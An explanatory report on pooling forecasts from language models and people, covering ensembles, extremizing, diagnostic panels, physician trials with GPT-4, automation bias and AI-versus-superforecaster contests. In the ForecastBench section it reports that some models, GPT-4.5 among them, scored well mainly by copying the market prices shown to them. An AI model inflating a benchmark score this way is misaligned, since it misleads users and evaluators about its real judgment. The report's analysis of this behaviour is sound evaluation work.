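Two forecasters whose errors have a correlation of 0.2 do better together than any number whose errors have a correlation of 0.7. Language models' errors are probably more correlated than those of a varied group of people, because developers train the models on much of the same text and the models' searches often return the same news stories. Copies of one model have even more in common than different models do.

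Disagreement alone doesn't solve this. *Wisdom of LLM Crowds* defines diversity as weakly correlated errors, which is different from a wide spread of estimates. Adding random noise to ten copies of a forecast would spread them out, but averaging them would only remove some of that noise. Invented personalities may add little more than noise. Metaculus averaged forecasts across personalities in one bot and in a small 30-question experiment, and found little or no improvement.

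*AIA Forecaster*, the report on a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater, lets us estimate how much averaging repeated runs can improve forecasts. On 498 questions from the benchmark ForecastBench, one run of the system scored 0.1182 and the average of ten runs scored 0.1140. Averaging ten independent runs removes nine tenths of the variance between runs, so the improvement of 0.0042 implies a variance of about 0.0047. A typical run's forecast therefore differs from the average forecast by about 7 percentage points. Even a million runs would lower the score only to about 0.1135. Five runs would achieve 80% of the possible gain, which fits the report's finding, on another set of questions, that most of the benefit comes from the first five runs.

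A forecaster with different information can add more, even if it is less accurate overall. On a harder set of questions from a prediction market, the AIA system scored 0.126 and the market price 0.111. A mixture that gave the system about one third of the weight scored 0.106, better than either alone. On an easier set, where the system scored 0.075 and the market 0.097, adding the market price did not help.

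### Crowds of models

*Wisdom of the Silicon Crowd* (Schoenegger and colleagues, 2024) was the early test of a crowd of models. Twelve models forecast 31 yes/no questions from a live tournament, and the researchers took the median forecast for each question. Its accuracy was statistically indistinguishable from that of a crowd of 925 people, but with so few questions the test could have detected only a large difference. The models' average forecast was also well above 50%, although the outcomes were split almost evenly. Taking the median doesn't remove a lean towards "yes" that most of the models share, however many models there are.

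By summer 2026 there were far more bots to combine. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compared teams of bots with ten professional forecasters on Metaculus. A team of the ten best bots finished 0.26 points per question behind the professionals, a gap that chance could easily explain (p = 0.935). A team of all 274 bots finished 12.08 points behind. The scale is logarithmic, so a 12-point gap on a yes/no question means giving the actual outcome about 11% less probability than the professionals did. Every team of 30 or more bots did worse than the top ten.

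The variance formula assumes that all the forecasters are equally good, so it can't explain why adding bots made the team worse. Suppose a good forecaster's error has variance a, a weak one's has variance b, and the errors are independent. The variance of their average is (a + b)/4, which is less than a only if b is less than 3a. If the errors are positively correlated, b has to be even smaller for the weak forecaster to help. Anyone assembling a team of bots therefore has to select for quality as well as variety, using earlier results because the selection comes before the questions resolve.

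Some developers already select for variety. The British startup Mantic designed an experimental combination of Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and a smaller model it had trained on forecasting questions. It kept the smaller model partly because that model's errors differed from the others'. Mixing models had no clear relationship with performance among bots in Metaculus' spring 2026 tournament (a correlation of −0.10), but the makers who mixed models may also have used different models and searches from those who didn't.

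### Extremizing

An average can be too cautious even when every forecaster is well calibrated. Suppose three forecasters start at even odds, and each has one piece of evidence that moves her to 70%, or odds of 7 to 3. Their average is 70%, which is right if they all read the same article. But if their evidence is independent, the odds should multiply to (7/3)³, or 12.7 to 1, and the group's forecast should be 93%.

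Extremizing corrects for this by moving the combined forecast away from 50%. A common formula works with the logarithm of the odds:

log[P/(1 − P)] = d × average of log[p/(1 − p)],

where each p is one person's forecast, P is the combined forecast and d sets the strength of the correction. In the example, the right value of d is 1 if all the evidence is shared and 3 if none is. The AIA system uses √3, or about 1.73, a value proposed by Neyman and Roughgarden. Applied to three forecasts of 70%, this gives 81%.

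Whether 81% is an improvement depends on how much evidence the forecasters share. If their evidence is independent and the true chance is 93%, extremizing reduces the avoidable part of the expected Brier score from about 0.052 to 0.013. If their evidence is shared and the true chance is 70%, extremizing raises that part from zero to 0.013. Extremizing therefore works better for a large group of strangers who each know something different than for a team whose members have pooled their evidence and already adjusted their forecasts to reflect it.

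Baron and colleagues give a second reason to extremize in *Two Reasons to Make Aggregated Probability Forecasts More Extreme* (2014). Someone who should say 95% can be far too low but at most five points too high, so random errors pull the average towards 50%.

Applying the formula to the average of the AIA system's ten runs improved its score from 0.1140 to 0.1076, a larger gain than averaging had produced. *AIA Forecaster* attributes the gain to hedging by the model, which might say 60% when the chance is really 85%, and suggests that training on people's ratings caused the hedging. Pooled evidence is unlikely to be the main reason, since the ten runs used the same model and search tools. Extremizing also improved the superforecasters' combined forecasts, which did best with a d of 1.72, compared with 2.27 for the system. The system still scored better when both were extremized.

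Other models' forecasts need to be moved toward 50% instead. In Schoenegger and colleagues' experiment with prompts, the 2024 models' forecasts were already slightly too extreme, by the calculation in the section on prompts. Extremizing them with the AIA system's value would have worsened their score from about 0.22 to about 0.24, hardly better than always forecasting 50%. Among the spring 2026 bots, extremizing had a correlation of −0.30 with performance. This correlation was not significant after correction for the number of features tested, but it does not support extremizing by default.

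A safer approach is to estimate the correction from a system's own record. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses a standard method called Platt scaling, which multiplies the log-odds by one fitted number and adds another. A multiplier above 1 extremizes forecasts, while one below 1 moves them towards 50%. The added number corrects a lean towards "yes" or "no". When Metaculus fitted such a correction to forecasts by its tournament bots, their Brier score on yes/no questions improved by 0.016.

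The past questions used for fitting have to resemble the questions the system will face. Platt scaling lowered the AIA system's score to 0.1071 when fitted to other questions from the same benchmark, but only to 0.1104 when fitted to a different benchmark. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* warns that its estimates may be optimistic, because forecasts made on different dates about the same event could appear in both the fitting data and the test data.

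Extremizing is also risky in forecasts of rare disasters. With d at √3, a forecast of 5% becomes 0.6%, which understates the probability eightfold if 5% was right.

### A supervisor that can search

A supervisor who reads the reasoning behind ten forecasts might notice that one rests on a mistake, which can't be detected with a formula for combining the forecasts. The AIA system's developers gave another model the ten forecasts and their reasoning, and tried several ways of using that model.

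| Method | Brier score |
|---|---|
| One run, chosen at random | 0.1182 |
| A model picks the best of ten runs | 0.1191 |
| A model reads all ten and writes a new forecast | 0.1168 |
| Plain average of ten runs | 0.1140 |
| A model finds the disagreements, searches for answers, then revises | 0.1125 |
| Plain average with Platt scaling | 0.1076 |

When the model picked the best of its ten runs, the result was no better than choosing one at random. Having it write a new forecast from all ten was worse than taking a plain average, and the developers found that it gave too much weight to unusual opinions. The propose-evaluate-select prompt, which also asked a model to choose among its own answers, failed in a similar way.

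The supervisor did better once it could search. For example, if five runs assumed that an event happens once a decade and five assumed once a year, the supervisor could look up the frequency. The supervisor also reported its confidence in each revision, and the system used the plain average unless that confidence was high. So the improvement may come partly from ignoring the supervisor when it was unsure.

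The improvement over the plain average was only 0.0015, and it may disappear in the finished system. *AIA Forecaster* reports the same score, 0.1076, for Platt scaling on a plain average and for the full system with the supervisor. On those figures, the supervisor does not improve the score once Platt scaling is applied.

### A panel of physicians played by one model

Microsoft's diagnostic system gives a dissenter a larger role. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into a step-by-step exercise. The diagnosing system starts with a few sentences about the patient, then asks questions or orders tests until it commits to a diagnosis. A second model has the case file and provides only the information the system requests. Each visit and test has a price.

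In Microsoft's system, one model plays five physicians. Dr. Hypothesis keeps a ranked list of the three most likely diagnoses, and Dr. Test-Chooser picks tests that would distinguish between them. Dr. Challenger plays devil's advocate by looking for contrary evidence and proposing tests that could prove the leading diagnosis wrong. Dr. Stewardship objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and Dr. Checklist checks the panel's work for errors.

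| System | Correct diagnoses | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's o3 alone | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 as a panel | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 as a panel, set for maximum accuracy | 85.5% | $7,184 |

The cheaper panel solved only about four more of the 304 cases than o3 alone, a difference that could easily be chance, but it cut costs by 69%. The most accurate version solved about 21 more than o3 alone. Across models from several developers, the panel raised accuracy by an average of 11 percentage points.

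Self-criticism has done much less well in forecasting, where neither the experiment with prompts nor the spring 2026 survey found a clear benefit. However, we can't attribute the diagnostic gain to Dr. Challenger, because the comparison changed all five roles at once, and Nori and colleagues also credit cost estimates between rounds and the combining of several responses. The unaided o3 also had a deliberately minimal prompt, so fuller instructions for a single physician might have achieved some of the same gain.

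If the challenger does help, it is probably because its objections lead to new evidence. A model that criticizes its own forecast without searching can only reconsider the evidence it already has, and its objections come from the same parameters as the forecast. When Dr. Challenger proposes a test, the result comes from the case file. The AIA supervisor also fits this pattern, since it beat the plain average only when it could search.

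The exercise probably makes such tests look more useful than they are in a hospital. The model that holds the case file has access to the final diagnosis. When the system orders a test that the published case doesn't mention, that model generates a result consistent with the case, so a test for a wrong diagnosis will tend to come back negative. Real tests produce false alarms, so a challenger who orders many tests will sometimes lead the panel away from the right answer.

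Experiments on debate between models also suggest that outside information matters. *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate* (Du et al., 2023) found that copies of a model became more accurate when they read one another's answers and revised their own. But the copies could only tell one another things that each could have worked out alone, and *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (Huang et al., 2023) found that on mathematics problems, a majority vote among the same number of independent answers did better than debate.

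Debate did help in an experiment by Khan and colleagues, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024). Two models that had read a story argued for opposite answers to a question about it, and a judge who had not read the story chose between them. Judges were right more often after a debate than without one. The debaters had information that the judge lacked, and each had a reason to quote the passages the other left out.

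According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, some of the best forecasting systems have models from different firms research parts of a question and debate the answer. Such a debate could benefit both from the models making different errors and from their having different evidence. A developer could test whether the arguing itself helps by giving the same models the same research and comparing the debate's answer with a plain average of their separate forecasts.

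## People working with AI: what the analyst still has to be taught

A formula or another model can combine several forecasts, but in a hospital or an intelligence agency a person usually makes the final judgment and signs the assessment. If a language model has helped her, she has to form her own view, read the model's, weigh the two and report a conclusion.

Suppose a patient is short of breath, and one in five patients like him has a blood clot in the lung, so the starting odds of a clot are 1 to 4. His file contains a blood test result that is three times as likely with a clot as without one. An AI model that has only the file should therefore estimate the odds at 3 to 4, a probability of 43%. The physician also sees that one of his legs is swollen, which is four times as likely with a clot, but she hasn't yet added this to the file. If the two findings are independent, the odds given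 both are 12 to 4, a probability of 75%.

The physician's 75% already reflects everything in the file, so she should keep it. If she averages the two figures, she gets 59% and loses part of what she learned at the bedside. If she triples her odds again because the model also found signs of a clot, she counts the blood test twice and gets 90%.

| Step | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Form a view | She reads the model's answer first and never works out her own |
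| See the model's view | She gives the model her opinion first, and its answer repeats part of it |
| Weigh the two | She accepts wrong advice, rejects right advice or counts shared evidence twice |
| Report | She doesn't mention the model, so a colleague who consults it too takes its view for a second opinion |

Accepting wrong advice because it comes from a machine is called automation bias. The opposite error can cost just as much when the machine is good. Suppose a model gets 90 of 100 cases right. A physician who checks its answers corrects half of its 10 mistakes, but she also replaces 10% of its 90 right answers with wrong ones. She gains five cases and loses nine, so the two together get 86 right. In general, if the model is right with probability m, her check improves the results only if

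(1 − m)c > mr,

where c is the share of wrong answers she corrects and r is the share of right answers she spoils. With m at 90%, c has to be more than nine times r. With m at 60%, one and a half times is enough, and the same physician would raise the total from 60 to 74. A check that was worth having with last year's model can therefore do harm with this year's, although the person doing it is no worse than before.

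### Good and bad advice for forecasters

In *AI-Augmented Predictions*, Schoenegger, Park and colleagues (2024) tested how much the quality of the advice matters. In November 2023, 991 people recruited online forecast six quantities, such as the number of migrants who would reach Europe by sea in December and the year-end price of a dollar in roubles. One group could consult GPT-4 Turbo, prompted with superforecasters' advice that included starting from base rates. A second group had the same model with instructions to neglect base rates and be overconfident. The control group had an older, weaker model with instructions not to forecast.

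The table gives the errors on a scale that makes the six questions comparable. Lower is better.

| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error without the Bitcoin question | Error of the group's median without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasting | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |
| Weak model, no forecasts | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |

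Across all six questions, each assistant reduced the error by about a quarter, and the difference between them could easily be chance. But the superforecasting assistant's own answers were closer to the truth on every question. On the question about migrants, its answer was 20% too high, while the overconfident assistant's was 471% too high. People with the overconfident assistant still did better on three of the six questions, so they evidently did not just copy what they read.

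One of those three questions was about the computing power of the Bitcoin network, and many participants seem to have answered with the price of a bitcoin instead. Users of the overconfident assistant gave far higher numbers, which happened to be closer to the truth. Without this question, people given good advice forecast more accurately than people given bad advice. But Schoenegger and colleagues removed the question after seeing the results, so this finding is only suggestive.

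The last column matters more for an organization that pools its analysts' views. Bad advice still improved the average individual's forecast, perhaps because seeing any number of roughly the right size helps people avoid absurd guesses. But it made the group's median worse than the control group's, probably because taking the median can't remove an error that everyone got from the same assistant.

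The experiment had no group without AI, so it shows that people forecast better with these two assistants than with a weak one that refused to forecast, but not that they forecast better with an assistant than on their own.

### Physicians with a language model

In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024) gave 50 American physicians an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. Half of them could use GPT-4 as well as their usual references. Everyone filled in a grid modelled on deliberate reflection, listing three possible diagnoses, the findings for and against each, a final choice and the next steps. Graders who did not know which group a physician was in scored the whole grid.

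The median score was 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it. The true difference could plausibly be anywhere from 4 points worse to 8 points better with GPT-4. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

Some of the physicians probably had the right answers on their screens and rejected them, but there are other explanations for the model's higher score. The researchers had refined the prompt they used for the model alone, while the physicians had to write their own. The grid also rewards thoroughness, and a model can list every relevant finding in seconds, while a physician with an hour for six cases has to be brief. The model attempted the six cases only three times, and its lead over the unaided physicians could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 30 points.

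A second trial from the same group had a better result. *Large Language Model Influence on Management Reasoning* describes the trial, in which 92 physicians worked through five cases about what to do for a patient. Experts had agreed on the scoring rules through a Delphi process. According to the review *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care*, GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points (plausible range 2.7 to 10.2). The physicians who used it also spent about two minutes longer on each case, which may explain some of the gain.

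Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, kept the cases and scoring of the 2024 trial but changed how physicians used the model. Their version of GPT-4 gave its own assessment and pointed out where it agreed and disagreed with the physician's. The 70 physicians either saw the model's assessment first or wrote their own answers before consulting it.

| Who answered | Average score |
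|---|---|
| Physicians without AI | 75% |
| Physicians who answered first, then saw the model's view | 82% |
| Physicians who saw the model's view first | 85% |
| The model alone | 87% |

(The article's abstract gives 90% for the model alone.) With both ways of working, physicians scored higher than they did unaided, but no higher than the model alone. The 75% comes from the first answers of physicians who later consulted the model, so nobody in this trial reconsidered a case without AI. Some of the rise from 75% to 82% may come from taking a second look.

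The largest gain comes from a trial of 58 physicians in Pakistan, led by researchers at LUMS, a university in Lahore. LUMS reports that physicians scored 71% with GPT-4o and 43% without it. This result weakens a conclusion in Sánchez's 2026 review of AI and clinical reasoning, *Augmentation or erosion?*, that AI helps physicians with narrow detection tasks but not with open-ended diagnosis. Sánchez based the claim about diagnosis on the 2024 trial alone.

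### When the advice is wrong

The model was usually right in these trials, so physicians would usually gain by deferring to it. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports what happened when some of the advice was wrong. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six cases in 75 minutes and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers planted errors in three of the six recommendations. This group scored 73.3% on average, against 84.9% for the group with the original advice. Its first-choice diagnosis was right in 76.1% of cases, against 90.5% for the other group.

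These averages include the three cases in which everyone received sound advice. If the bad advice lowered accuracy only in the other three, the physicians got about 62% of those right instead of 90%. So they often resisted the bad advice, but still missed more than a quarter of the diagnoses they would have got right with good advice. Half of the recommendations were wrong, far more than a user would normally see, and this could have made the physicians more suspicious or more confused than usual.

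The trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether bad advice is worse than none. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a paper on medical education, describes a simulated study of 223 health professionals that suggests it is. Wrong advice pushed accuracy below what people managed unaided, though correct advice made a correct decision about ten times as likely. The same paper reports that juniors and non-specialists agree with wrong advice more often, and that people defer more when an answer is hard to check. Having the system explain its answer doesn't reliably help and sometimes increases trust in a wrong one, as one would expect if the explanation is just more persuasive text from the same source.

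Overreliance may be worse during a live consultation, because a physician who hears a diagnosis before finishing the history may never ask the question that would have ruled it out. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* tested a system that makes suggestions while the physician is still questioning the patient, and also found signs of overreliance.

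### Thirty ventures

Csaszar, Peterson and Wilde (2026), in *The Strategic Foresight of LLMs*, tested whether human judgment adds anything to a good model's forecasts. They chose 30 technology projects on Kickstarter, a site where the public pays in advance for new products, and asked models and people which would raise the most money. The forecasts were made in autumn 2025, while fundraising was still under way. Models and people read the same summaries of about 500 words, written by GPT-5 without the projects' names.

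Each model compared every pair of projects in both orders. The same comparisons were split among 346 managers recruited online, and three investors with MBA training each ranked all 30 projects. The table gives the correlation between each ranking and the true one, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no better than random guessing.

| Ranking | Correlation with money raised |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, the best model | 0.74 |
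| Average of the models | 0.51 |
| Best investor | 0.45 |
| The managers together | 0.19 |
| Worst investor | 0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro combined with the best investor | 0.67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro combined with GPT-5 Mini | 0.77 |

Combining the best model's ranking with the best investor's made it less accurate. Csaszar and colleagues call this an "augmentation trap", in which people add a human check for safety and lose accuracy. The human ranking came from that one investor, not from the 346 managers. The researchers merged the two finished lists without the investor seeing the model's ranking and responding to it.

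A little algebra shows what went wrong. If two rankings have correlations a and b with the outcome and ρ with each other, their average has a correlation with the outcome of roughly

(a + b) / √(2 + 2ρ).

With a at 0.74 for the model and b at 0.45 for the investor, the reported 0.67 implies that ρ was about 0.58. The investor mostly agreed with the model, and where they differed, the model was usually closer. The best possible weighting would have given the investor almost no weight. If ρ had been 0.2, the same investor would have raised the combined figure to about 0.77. Whether a weaker judge helps depends on how much her errors differ from the stronger judge's, and the same is true when developers combine models.

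The trap also depends on knowing which model to trust. Nobody knew beforehand that Gemini 2.5 Pro would come first, and the models finished in a noticeably different order in a second round with 26 other projects. For someone who had picked an average model, with a correlation of 0.51, adding the best investor's ranking would have raised the correlation slightly, to about 0.54, if the two rankings were equally similar. But nobody knew which investor would be best either, and adding the worst one would have made the result worse.

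An investor may also care more about finding the few big successes than about ordering the failures. The managers' top five projects raised 85% as much as the true top five, while the best investor's raised 50%. On this measure the managers were about as good as the leading models. But the most successful project accounts for about 41% of the money raised by the true top five, so much of the gap between the managers and the best investor may depend on whether they picked that one project.

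### When a human check adds information

Good Judgment Inc, the company that grew out of the Good Judgment Project, says that superforecasters working with AI do better than either alone. Its *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* argues mainly that machines rely on the past, so people can still contribute when data are sparse and circumstances are changing. The company sells superforecasters' forecasts to governments and businesses, so it has a commercial interest in these claims being true.

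It has some independent support, since adding a market price, which pools many traders' judgments, improved the AIA system's forecasts on hard questions but not on easier ones.

The forecaster Robert de Neufville (2026), who works with a company that builds AI forecasters, leans the other way in *Tetlock Among the Machines*. He used to think that judgment gained from living in the world was a large part of forecasting. He now suspects that people often rely on it because a proper analysis would take too long, whereas a model can do a week of his research in half an hour. He considers it an open question how much human supervision these systems still need. But he lists faults that a supervisor could correct. AI forecasters can't open some web pages, sometimes misapply probability, and miss connections that other forecasters would make.

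A person who opens a page the program couldn't load, or who has seen a patient's swollen leg, adds evidence the model lacked. She can also help if she recognizes a type of case the model often gets wrong. But if she rereads the same file and changes the model's answer because it feels wrong, she will mostly add noise, unless she is about as accurate as the model and makes different mistakes.

The trials are poorly suited to measuring the first kind of contribution. The physicians and the model worked from the same written cases, in which other clinicians had already picked out the relevant facts, and the investors read the same summaries as the models. The physicians did not examine patients, and the investors did not call founders. The trials are therefore good evidence against having a person second-guess a strong model on the same material, but only weak evidence against involving a person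 at all.

### Which training helps

Warning people about automation bias, the obvious remedy, may not be enough. The physicians who received the planted errors had all completed a 20-hour course on AI that included how to evaluate a model's answers critically, and they were still misled. The course may still have helped, because untrained physicians might have done even worse. The trial with the large gain doesn't show whether training helps either. Its preprint, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, reports that everyone took the training before the researchers divided them into groups, so the 28-point difference measures the effect of access to the model, not of the course. To find out what a course adds, researchers would have to train half of the physicians, then give the model to half of the trained physicians and half of the untrained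 ones.

Friedman could warn NATO officials which way they erred, but people using AI can trust the model too much or too little. Warning them against trusting it too much could lead them to reject more of its right answers.

Another common recommendation is to commit to a first estimate before looking at the model's. This did not help in the experiment by Everett and colleagues. Physicians who answered first scored 3 points lower than those who saw the model's view first, a difference that could be due to chance, and did significantly worse on the final diagnosis and next steps. The model was better than the physicians, so anything that kept them closer to their own first answers would tend to lower their scores. Answering first might protect them if the model were worse.

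The test was also flawed because the physicians pasted their answers into the conversation before the model gave its assessment. The model was told to analyse the case independently first, but it doesn't seem to have done so. In a sample of 58 cases, the model's list included all three of a physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when it had received them, and 3% of the time when it had not. A physician who took this agreement as confirmation would have been counting her own opinion twice. The remedy lies more in software than in training. The program can send the case to the model without the physician's answer, save the model's assessment, and only then compare it with the physician's.

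Committing first also leaves a record. Because the physicians had written down their first answers, Everett and colleagues could count how often consulting the model helped. Scores for the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. A hospital that saved both answers could do the same for each physician, and work out how often she corrects the model's mistakes and how often she replaces its right answers with wrong ones. These two rates are c and r in the formula above, and few people could estimate their own.

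She also needs to know m, how often the model is right on cases of this kind. If it is right nine times in ten, she should overrule it only on evidence that is more than nine times as likely when the model is wrong as when it is right. An unexpected finding at the bedside may meet that standard, but a vague doubt won't. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a Lahore University of Management Sciences trial that began in January 2026, tells physicians how accurate ChatGPT-5.1 is overall and colour-codes each recommendation by confidence.

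The trial tests the two aids together, so it can't separate their effects, and they could work quite differently. A physician can use an overall accuracy figure to judge how much to trust the model on average, but not which answers to doubt. The colours could help her identify those answers, but only if the model's confidence is higher when it is right. That was not true of the model that Damani and colleagues trained on correctness alone.

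### Losing the skill to check

All of this assumes that the person can still form her own view. The best-known evidence that she may lose this ability comes from a 2025 study of colonoscopy, in which physicians use a camera to check the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI systems mark suspicious spots on the screen during the exam. Sánchez reports that physicians found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before their clinics introduced AI. Once AI was in routine use, they found adenomas in only 22.4% of the patients they examined without it.

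That is a drop of about a fifth, but the study compared two periods and did not assign physicians at random. The patients examined without AI in the second period may have differed from those in the first, or the physicians may have been busier. Sánchez therefore treats the result as a warning sign, not proof, and notes that it doesn't show how long such a loss would last.

In a randomized trial with 685 patients, AI assistance raised the share in whom physicians found adenomas from 40.4% to 54.8%. If this gain and the decline in what physicians find without AI both applied to the same clinic, patients would be better off on average as long as the AI was running in more than about 30% of examinations. The greater danger is that a physician who finds less on her own may also be less able to notice what the AI has missed. She would then correct the system less often as she came to depend on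 it more, and the clinic's overall detection rate could stay high enough to hide the problem.

Analysts who stopped drafting assessments themselves could lose skill in the same way, though colonoscopy depends largely on visual attention and may be a poor guide to reasoning about evidence. Sánchez recommends measuring people's performance both with and without AI. An agency could do this by having each analyst complete a few assessments a month without AI, which would also help her stay in practice.

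## What forecasting contests show about AI judgment

How far an analyst should defer to an AI forecaster depends on the forecaster's accuracy, and the most direct evidence of that comes from contests between AI systems and people. By late 2026, the best systems and the best human forecasters were too close in accuracy to tell apart, at least on questions that get a clear answer within months. But a system can score well by repeating what other forecasters think, so a good score is not always evidence of good judgment.

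### ForecastBench and the claim of parity

The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, which scores people and AI systems on two kinds of yes/no question. A program generates dataset questions by filling in templates with public data, such as share prices, economic statistics and records of armed conflict. Market questions come from sites such as Polymarket and Metaculus, where other people have already put a probability on the event. The institute considers market questions the better test of human-like skill because they often concern one-off events, while dataset questions mostly reward looking up data and calculating base rates.

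In July 2026 the institute announced that several AI systems had probably reached parity with superforecasters. The top system, Cassi AI's, had a p-value of 0.41: if it and the superforecasters were equally accurate, chance would produce a gap at least this large, in the same direction, about 41% of the time. The p-values for systems from xAI and Google DeepMind ranged from 0.14 to 0.16. On market questions alone, Cassi's system became the first AI system to rank above the superforecasters' median forecast.

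A high p-value doesn't show that two forecasters are equally accurate, because a test with too little data can miss a large difference. The superforecasters and the AI systems also answered different questions, so on market questions the institute compares each of them with the market. It takes a forecaster's Brier score (lower is better) and subtracts the market price's score on the same questions.

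Dominus (2026), a pseudonymous analyst, recalculated these scores in *The Copier Line* from the benchmark's public data as of August. The superforecasters scored 0.083 on their 57 resolved market questions against the market's 0.100, a lead of 0.017. Cassi's system led the market by 0.022 on its own questions. Given the margins of error on these two leads, the system could be anywhere from 0.029 better than the superforecasters to 0.020 worse. The comparison therefore can't rule out a difference in either direction as large as the superforecasters' lead over the market.

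The case for AI is stronger on dataset questions. AI systems matched the superforecasters on these in May, and by July 17 entries ranked above them on a preliminary leaderboard that covers only dataset questions. Early rankings can reverse, though. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on that leaderboard in March, but three had fallen below them by mid-April as more questions resolved.

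### A human baseline from 2024

Good Judgment has a commercial interest in disputing the parity claim, but some of its objections are sound. The institute last collected superforecasters' predictions in July 2024. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the benchmark compares AI systems that keep improving with two-year-old forecasts by people who worked largely alone and seldom updated them. About eight superforecasters answered each question, while a basic commission from the company uses at least 16, who can revise their forecasts and face a team appointed to challenge them. The Good Judgment Project's own experiments found that teamwork improves accuracy, so the 2024 baseline probably understates how accurate superforecasters can be.

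The institute accepts that its comparison becomes less reliable with time, and it promised a new superforecaster round for autumn 2026. It does not appear to have published any results by early December. Top forecasters now use AI in their research, so unless the institute forbids this, the new baseline will measure people with AI assistance.

The benchmark's scoring has added to the confusion. Since March 2026 it has used a Brier Index, which gives 50 for always saying 50% and 100 for perfect foresight. In April, Good Judgment pointed out that superforecasters led the nearest AI system on market questions by 80.3 to 75.8. By August the superforecasters' index had fallen to 75.6, although none of their forecasts had changed. Dominus traces the fall to the rest of the question pool, which had become harder and pulled everyone's index down. Cassi's system stood at 76.6 in August, so anyone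 who compared it with the superforecasters' April score of 80.3 would wrongly conclude that people were still well ahead.

Good Judgment also objects to the questions. Developers have known the dataset templates for two years and can prepare for them, while the superforecasters were seeing them for the first time. Some market questions, such as whether Messi would score more World Cup goals than Ronaldo, also depend mostly on statistics. ForecastBench asks questions up to ten years ahead, but most of those that have resolved are short-range. A new human baseline wouldn't fix this, because nobody can score a ten-year forecast until ten years have passed.

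### Scoring well by repeating the price

ForecastBench shows entrants the market price from ten days before their forecasts are due. Suppose the price implies a 70% chance of an event whose true chance is 80%. The table gives the expected Brier score for four possible forecasts.

| Forecast | Expected Brier score | Gain over the price |
|---|---|---|
| 70%, copied from the market | 0.1700 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.1625 | +0.0075 |
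| 80% | 0.1600 | +0.0100 |
| 95% | 0.1825 | −0.0125 |

The copied forecast scores far better than a constant 50%, which would earn 0.25, but it tells the user nothing that she couldn't have read on the market's website. If m is the price, f the forecast and q the true chance, the expected gain over the price is

(m − q)² − (f − q)².

This is zero for a copier, and positive only when the forecast is closer to the truth than the price was.

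Some models copy the market prices they are shown. The benchmark's managers reported that GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the prices it had seen and matched them exactly on 26 of 122 questions. The institute also runs its own simpler models with and without the price. According to Dominus, they typically score 51.5 on the Brier Index without it, hardly better than always forecasting 50%, and 68.1 with it. Submitting the price unchanged would score 70.9, so nearly all of these models' apparent skill came from the market, and their changes to the price lowered their scores slightly.

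Dominus also tested 527 sets of forecasts against the market price. After correction for the number of tests, 442 were significantly worse and none was significantly better. The calculation uses the price on the day forecasts were due, although Dominus describes it as the price the forecasters had been shown. The due-date price is ten days newer and more accurate (a Brier score of 0.077, against 0.084). It is a fair standard for a system that can look up the latest price, but harder to beat than the price in the prompt. On the main leaderboard, 69 of 273 entries scored better than copying the older price would have, though some may have been lucky.

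Only Cassi's system and the superforecasters came close to clearly beating the newer price, with p-values of 0.004 and 0.017 before correction. Dominus argues that these two should be judged without the correction because other people had singled them out before the analysis. The argument is reasonable for the superforecasters, who earned their title in earlier tournaments, but less convincing for Cassi's system, which the institute had singled out because it was already doing well on some of the same questions.

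A forecaster can agree closely with the market without copying it. About half of the market questions have prices within five points of 0 or 100%, and any competent forecaster will end up near the price on those. The superforecasters saw the prices too, and some of their written reasons mention the prices.

A forecaster that is less accurate than the market price can still be useful. Bridgewater's AIA system did worse than the market on hard questions, but mixing its forecasts with the market price improved on the price alone, so they contained information that the price lacked. A benchmark could therefore report how much more accurate each entrant is than the price and how much the price improves when the entrant's forecast is mixed in, both of which would be zero for an entrant that only copied the price.

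Trading profits also measure the gain over the price. Hindustan Times reports that a developer at Preseen, an AI forecasting company, turned $35 into $1.94 million in seven months on the prediction market Kalshi. But successful traders get more attention than unsuccessful ones. Astral Codex Ten points out that an AI can look for mispriced bets in hundreds of markets a week, so its profits may come as much from speed and diligence as from better judgment on any one question.

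Good Judgment cites a Financial Times test in which an AI system only matched the market on the Federal Reserve's interest-rate decisions. The system's explanation for one forecast was that it had relied heavily on market-based trackers. Superforecasters reportedly did better, keeping their forecast of a September 2025 rate cut at 100% while the market was in the low 90s. That one success is weak evidence because a 92% forecast would have scored only 0.006 worse. The test began with the November 2024 decision, so it covers only about a dozen decisions.

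### Bots against professionals

Metaculus runs contests that avoid several of these problems. Its professional forecasters and the AI bots answer the same questions, and the bots can't see the professionals' forecasts. The professionals have three days for each question and can read one another's forecasts and comments, so they work at least partly as a team. Many answers are numbers, such as how many vehicles Tesla will deliver in a quarter, or choices among several options. Metaculus picks the ten best bots by their results on other questions, then compares their combined forecast with the professionals'.

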